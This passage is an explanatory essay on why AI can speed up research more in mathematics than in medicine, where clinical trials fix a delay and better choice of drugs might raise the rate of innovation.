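The amount of research work that AI cannot speed up varies greatly between fields. It is smallest in mathematics. Mathematicians need no laboratories or patients, and a computer can check a proof written in a language like Lean. Once someone has stated a problem clearly, AI can search the literature, try arguments and check the result, so hardly any step has to wait for a person.

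Mathematicians still have to choose the problems and understand the answers. If a team of AI agents writes a 191-page proof in a week, people may need months to learn what it means for the rest of the field. Whether this slows progress depends on whether AI systems need people to understand one proof before they can start on the next. They clearly don't when working through a list of open problems, but it is harder to say whether they do when building a new theory.

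An AI company can measure within days or weeks whether a new training method works, but each test uses computing power that other tests could have used.

Clinical trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, doctors have to give it to some people and not others and wait to see who has one. If a hypothetical drug took ten years to develop, six of them for trials and regulatory review, and AI made everything else instant, the drug would still take six years, or about 1.7 times as fast.

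Even that overstates the effect on the innovation rate. Suppose 50 drugs enter trials each year and five of them work. If developers need four years less to get each drug ready, patients benefit from getting every drug four years sooner, but they still get five new ones a year, so this is a level effect.

To raise the rate, developers would have to test more drugs or choose better ones. Testing ten times as many would take roughly ten times as many patients and much more money. Choosing better seems more promising. If AI understood disease well enough that 15 of the 50 drugs worked instead of five, the rate would triple without any trial ending sooner. So in medicine, AI's largest contribution might come from better decisions about what to test, a kind of gain that the time-share formula leaves out. But AI would need evidence about what works in people to make those decisions, and much of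 that evidence comes from trials.
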